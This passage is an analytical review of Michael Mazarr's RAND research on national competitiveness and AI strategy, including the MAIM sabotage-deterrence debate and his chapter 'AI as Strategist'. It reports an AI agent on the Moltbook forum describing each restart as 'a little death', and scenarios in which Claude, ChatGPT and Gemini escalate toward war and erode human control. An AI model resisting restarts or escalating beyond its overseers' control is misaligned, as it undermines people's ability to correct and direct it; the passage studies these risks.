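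At a talk in July 2022, summarised in NSI's *The Real Way to Succeed in a Rivalry* (2022), Mazarr went further and said the United States was better aligned with the sources of advantage than China or Russia. The study cannot support that claim, because the team had not ranked the country against its rivals and Mazarr had called the findings on the United States partial and preliminary. A full comparison with China was a goal for later work.

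Predictions of American decline also have a poor record. In *American Decline*, a New Left Review essay on the genre, D'Eramo observes that such predictions return with every military defeat and economic crisis. He cites the historian Victoria de Grazia's remark that writers who make them nearly always offer a way out, if the country follows their advice. Mazarr partly fits this description. He proposed broad aims, such as cutting bureaucracy and widening opportunity, but not specific policies.

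### How strong is the evidence?

Mazarr claims a "demonstrated causal association" between the seven characteristics and success. He means that the links vary from case to case and are hard to measure, but form a consistent pattern across many kinds of evidence. This claims more than correlation but less than a law of history. His intended readers may have wanted more, since military and civilian practitioners often regard academic social science with deep scepticism, as Blankshain and Stigler (2020) note in *Applying Method to Madness*, a guide to judging causal claims in policy analysis.

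The most serious danger is choosing cases by their success. If every dominant power was ambitious, ambition may be necessary for dominance, but it may have been just as common among the powers that failed, as it was in Germany and Japan in the 1930s. The team did examine failures, including the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union, which helps, but the choice of failures also matters. The political scientists James Mahoney and Gary Goertz recommend using only failures where success was possible, a rule discussed in *Appendix F*, a Cambridge University Press note on choosing negative cases. The hardest test for Mazarr's argument would be a country that was large and rich enough to dominate, had most of the seven characteristics and still lost. It is also much harder to know whether an observer in 1700 could have used the seven to pick Britain over France than to see them in the Britain of 1850.

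His emphasis on balance makes the theory harder to test, because one can blame a country's failure on too much or too little ambition depending on whether it was ambitious or cautious. To avoid this, someone would have to decide on the right amount before knowing the outcome, and Mazarr has no scale for doing so. The team tried for a long time to quantify the characteristics but gave up because the historical data were too poor.

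Cause and effect may also run the other way. A rich and victorious country can afford schools and laboratories, attracts immigrants and has good reason to feel confident. Modern research ought to help separate cause from effect, but much of it concerns growth and innovation, which a country can achieve without winning any rivalry.

Mazarr concedes much of this. He told the Niskanen Center that the final list was "somewhat subjective" and that he would accept removing an item if someone produced the historical evidence. He writes in the summary that the team wanted "to begin a debate, not end one". On the evidence so far, the seven characteristics are a sensible guide to what to examine in a country but a poor basis for predicting which of two rivals will win.

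### *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*

The 2022 study was the first phase of a three-year project. In the second, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent asked in *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (2024) why a nation can flourish in one period and fall behind in the next. They define a competitive paradigm as the set of economic, technological, military and social conditions that determines what a nation needs to succeed at a given time. Britain suited the early Industrial Revolution, with its small entrepreneurs, and its share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880. (The paper gives these as shares of all economic output, but its source, the historian Paul Kennedy, was counting manufacturing.) Britain then fell behind as mass production took over. Mazarr and his co-authors think most great powers fail at such transitions, and that those that succeed lead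 in the period's main sources of wealth and have a social contract that suits the times.

Mazarr and his colleagues expect the next few decades to reward the countries that best reform how they govern. They call their account of what nations need "a hypothesis, not a definitive finding", and it shares a weakness with the earlier study, because historians infer what a period demanded partly from who won. A sister study, described in RAND's *How U.S. Rivals Think About Competitive Advantage* (2024), found that Beijing and Moscow have a narrower recipe for success, which relies on nationalism and central authority. For Mazarr's team, perhaps the most urgent question for the United States is whether a closed, centrally planned system like China's can meet the new demands. Mazarr returned to the link between society and national success when he applied the seven characteristics to AI.

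## AI enters the work: rivalry, national strategy and society, 2023 to 2026

RAND brought Mazarr into AI research around the end of 2023. In June 2026 he told RAND's podcast *Policy Minded* that "two and a half years ago or so" it had drawn in several people with a background in national security and international relations to think about AI strategically, while colleagues worked on the technical questions. The date matches the launch of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, so he probably joined at or near its start. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe a mixed group of technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers who ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. Mitre and Predd don't claim to know when that will happen, but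 think it too dangerous to assume it won't.

The initiative has since become RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. RAND funds it from its own income and donors' gifts, not from a Pentagon commission. Mazarr works there as a strategist and has no technical background in AI. He said on the podcast that he still could not explain some important features of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. His biography on RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* lists deterrence, disinformation and East Asian security among his main interests, but not AI.

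### Sabotage as deterrence

Mazarr's first subject in the field was deterrence, which he had long studied. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might build weapons that no rival could resist, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Terrorists might misuse it, or its makers might lose control of it. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage the project before any of this could happen, by secretly disrupting the training of a model or by physically damaging the data centre. If every government knew this, none would dare try to be the only one to have superintelligence.

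They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They combined it with controls on the spread of advanced chips and investment to keep the United States competitive. They denied calling for attacks and said they were describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist between the major powers.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr returned to their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026. The three argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there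 is no obvious threshold for striking. A government would have little reason to give in, because halting its own project would be about as bad for it as losing the project to sabotage. It would also have a reason to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence first, it could prevent the attack altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argued that governments will spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation, inspections and talks about limits would make this less dangerous. They proposed setting one limit at the point where AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They also argued that a threat does not have to be exact, noting that no enemy has taken down the American power grid, although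 Washington has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a military response. Even a rival determined to go ahead, they added, would have to divert money from research to protection.

They argue convincingly that a state can delay a rival without bombing hundreds of sites, because data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a few weak points in the chip supply chain could delay everyone. But the original proposal promised more than delay. They also say that a rival that hardens its AI projects and refuses to negotiate confirms its hostile intentions. Yet any prudent government would protect its data centres, and Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own. His fear of misperception seems justified here, since a purely defensive step could look like preparation for a bid to dominate.

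Mazarr's alternative is a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch foreign progress closely and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would strengthen its infrastructure, its cyber defences and its ability to recover from disasters. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then rested on each side's certainty that the other could still retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM would make first strikes routine. Karl Mueller, his co-author in 2025, has since proposed a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which also relies on making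 American AI hard to disrupt.

All this depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one country mastery over another. He acknowledges that this "could all change" if there were a clear threshold, and that leaders might panic even if the threshold were imaginary. He found no sign that either government was yet thinking in those terms. He also asked ChatGPT to summarise his strategy and quoted the result with approval.

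### Six possible national strategies

Avoiding war is only part of what a national strategy for AI has to do. The Trump administration issued an AI Action Plan in July 2025, mostly about keeping America's technical lead. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, thought that few people were working on anything wider. They set out six model strategies, each built around a different aim. A summary that ChatGPT wrote for the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As gives them as follows:

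- keep the lead in advanced models, computing power and semiconductors;
- put AI to use throughout the American economy;
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks, from chips to cloud services;
- make AI safe at home, with licences for models and teams ready to respond to accidents;
- make sure that Americans share the benefits, in work, health care and education;
- share the benefits with other countries, which would also win the United States support.

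None of these is enough alone, and some conflict with each other. Licensing could slow the companies that provide the technical lead, and a country that dominates the world's networks gives other governments a reason to build their own.

The paper also discusses nine difficulties in making such a strategy. Progress in AI could stall or accelerate, and cheap open models could wipe out an expensive lead. Private companies build the technology, but it affects the whole public. Government agencies are slow and short of experts. Americans disagree about what they want from AI, since words such as "dignity" and "shared prosperity" mean different things to different people. According to its summary, the paper recommends setting clear goals, trying things locally and continuing to adjust.

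Mazarr and Agachi end with what they call "no-regret" steps, which make sense however AI develops. The ChatGPT summary's advice to policymakers includes a permanent national AI strategy centre, safety bodies with enforcement powers, retraining for workers, and infrastructure partnerships with allies. The summary describes this advice as based on the paper, so some of it may be ChatGPT's own. Few people would object to retraining, but anyone who thinks regulation will hand the lead to China would not consider the safety bodies a no-regret step.

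### *A New Age of Nations*

Two months later, Mazarr made his own choice among these aims clearer in RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026), arguing that success in the AI era is mainly a social challenge. Countries may end up with similar technology, he argues, and those that prosper will have people and institutions that can absorb the shocks and use the technology well. He examines how AI could strengthen or weaken each of the seven characteristics from his 2022 study.

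His main historical evidence is the Industrial Revolution. He told the podcast that French scientists did as much as British ones to advance the new technologies, but Britain pulled ahead because it was friendlier to entrepreneurs, had more private capital to invest, and had networks of engineers who tested and improved inventions. In RAND's earlier paper on competitive paradigms, Britain's industrialisation in 1880 scores 87 and France's 28, on a scale that sets Britain in 1900 at 100. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms to child labour, workers' rights, the environment and the political system.

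The comparison shows that invention alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence that social qualities made the difference, because Britain also had plentiful coal and avoided the revolutions and invasions that France went through. The reforms also fit the argument poorly, because they ran from the 1830s to the end of the century, when Britain was losing its lead. They may have made industrial society bearable, which is a good reason for reform, but they did not keep Britain ahead.

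AI could raise or lower national ambition. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that came close to the best American ones, many people in China took it as proof that the country's scientific hopes were coming true. Mazarr thinks success with AI could build similar confidence in any country. But people who let AI do their thinking (cognitive offloading), or who expect it to take their jobs, may stop striving. A country could then become richer and better armed while most of its citizens lost their drive.

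AI could also either reduce or expand opportunity. It can replace workers and make getting ahead seem impossible, or it can help someone without a lawyer argue a case against a local government office. Mazarr thinks the result depends on choices about whether AI increases people's agency, their power to act for themselves. He complained that Americans were having "almost zero dialogue" about those choices.

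In his essay on superintelligence, Mazarr expected the first of a long series of alarming incidents, possibly within months. He thought people might use AI to make a lethal pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and that models might cause harm nobody intended. He called some of these threats "far more than mere nuisances". On the podcast, he treated safety as a separate subject and said that one of his biggest worries was distrust. He said most people find AI far more mysterious than a steam engine, and many fear for their jobs. Some students refuse to use it because of the electricity and water it consumes, which has hampered attempts by California universities to make them learn it. He compared the mood to the Brexit slogan "take back control" and expected AI to make that feeling much stronger in an already divided country.

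RAND's newsletter lists the paper's five remedies:

- build up government's own competence in AI;
- teach people about AI and how to use it;
- improve the quality of public information, with AI and narrowly drawn laws;
- cut bureaucracy, by reforming institutions as they adopt AI;
- support uses of AI that widen opportunity.

Mazarr looks to states, local governments, charities, companies and citizens, rather than Washington, to do most of this. His reason is that the British reforms came from shifting alliances of activists, aristocrats and public figures. He would start with education. For two to five years, schools and teachers would try different approaches within agreed principles, and researchers would collect the results. He admits that China, which works by central directive, is moving faster on AI in schools, though he doesn't know how much of that effort reaches the classroom.

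### *AI as Strategist*

Governments could lose their agency too. In *AI as Strategist*, a chapter in a book from Johns Hopkins University Press, Mazarr (2026) imagines countries that let AI models run their foreign and defence policy, mostly against other countries' models. He begins with Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some of its users were people posing as agents, but many exchanges were genuine, and one agent wrote that each restart felt like "a little death". He asks what would happen if such agents competed on behalf of states.

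Mazarr gave strategic scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them respond to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. The chapter offers four hypotheses about strategy made by AI agents, and his account of them stresses speed, escalation and the loss of human control. The agents would make dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. Even models that understood the danger of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards war. Leaders might be afraid to take back control because they would then be responding more slowly than their opponent.

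Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since he ran only a few scenarios on a few models. A model told to seek advantage over a rival that is doing the same will probably produce a contest, so the set-up may have contributed as much to the spiral as the models did. A model's explanation of its own moves is also weak evidence of why it made them. The chapter is more persuasive about how people might come to rely on AI. Mazarr doubts that leaders would hand over strategy completely, but people already let AI make tiring and uncertain judgments for them, and a government could give up control gradually without deciding to.

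### Could a lead in frontier models decide the contest?

Many people in Washington think that whoever builds the best AI will win everything else. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* calls it conventional wisdom that an AI arms race will define the century and could be over by 2030. It quotes the Trump administration's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power". Hendrycks and Khoja explain that a country whose AI could do AI research unaided might improve it so fast that a rival a few months behind would never catch up. They quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

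Mazarr's history has no case like this. Power looms did not design better looms, and a country needed engineers, investors and factory workers to benefit from them. A country with AI that could improve itself and do the engineers' work would depend much less on the qualities that helped Britain. In his essay on superintelligence, Mazarr replies that fields such as biology are too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly, and that people still have to test discoveries and manufacture goods. Those limits would slow the leader down, but he doesn't estimate by how much, which matters a great deal if the lead is growing every month.

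Other writers share his doubts about the race. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that winning it guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances should stop mattering. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest as a marathon to put AI to use. These are good arguments against the importance of a small lead, but they have less force against Hendrycks and Khoja, who are worried about a lead that grows.

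Mazarr also sees a role for technology. In another paper of January 2026, described in a RAND newsletter, he urged the United States to fund large experiments that could leapfrog China, for example by developing what comes after 5G instead of competing with Huawei on existing networks. Resilient Equilibrium also requires the country to stay near the front in AI. His social thesis works best as an account of which countries will do well over several decades if several of them have comparable AI, but it cannot show that several will have it.

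### Could AI outrun reform?

The speed of AI progress is a problem for Mazarr's remedies even if no country gains a decisive lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly moved its forecast dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's middle estimate for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved the dates only slightly earlier, but the group felt somewhat more confident in them after improving its model and evidence.

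If the mid-2028 forecast is right, Mazarr's experiments in schools would be only two years old by then, even if they had begun at the time of the podcast, and could run for up to three more years. The forecast could be wrong, and AI that can write software does not immediately transform schools, courts and hospitals. But rapid progress would bring job losses and other shocks sooner, making Mazarr's worry about distrust more urgent and leaving less time to act on it. A July 2026 RAND paper likewise predicts that resilience will matter more as the harm from AI becomes more severe.

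His colleagues Chorev and Predd had already called for faster planning. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), they wanted officials to be ready for upheaval this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. After describing industrial-age reforms that took ten to forty years, Mazarr himself said, "We don't have that much time", and called for people in each field to start working out answers over the next couple of years. Some of his remedies could start that soon, since a school can add lessons on AI within a year and an agency can hire people who understand it. Others, such as cutting bureaucracy and restoring trust in government, take much longer, and American politicians were promising both well before chatbots became widely known.
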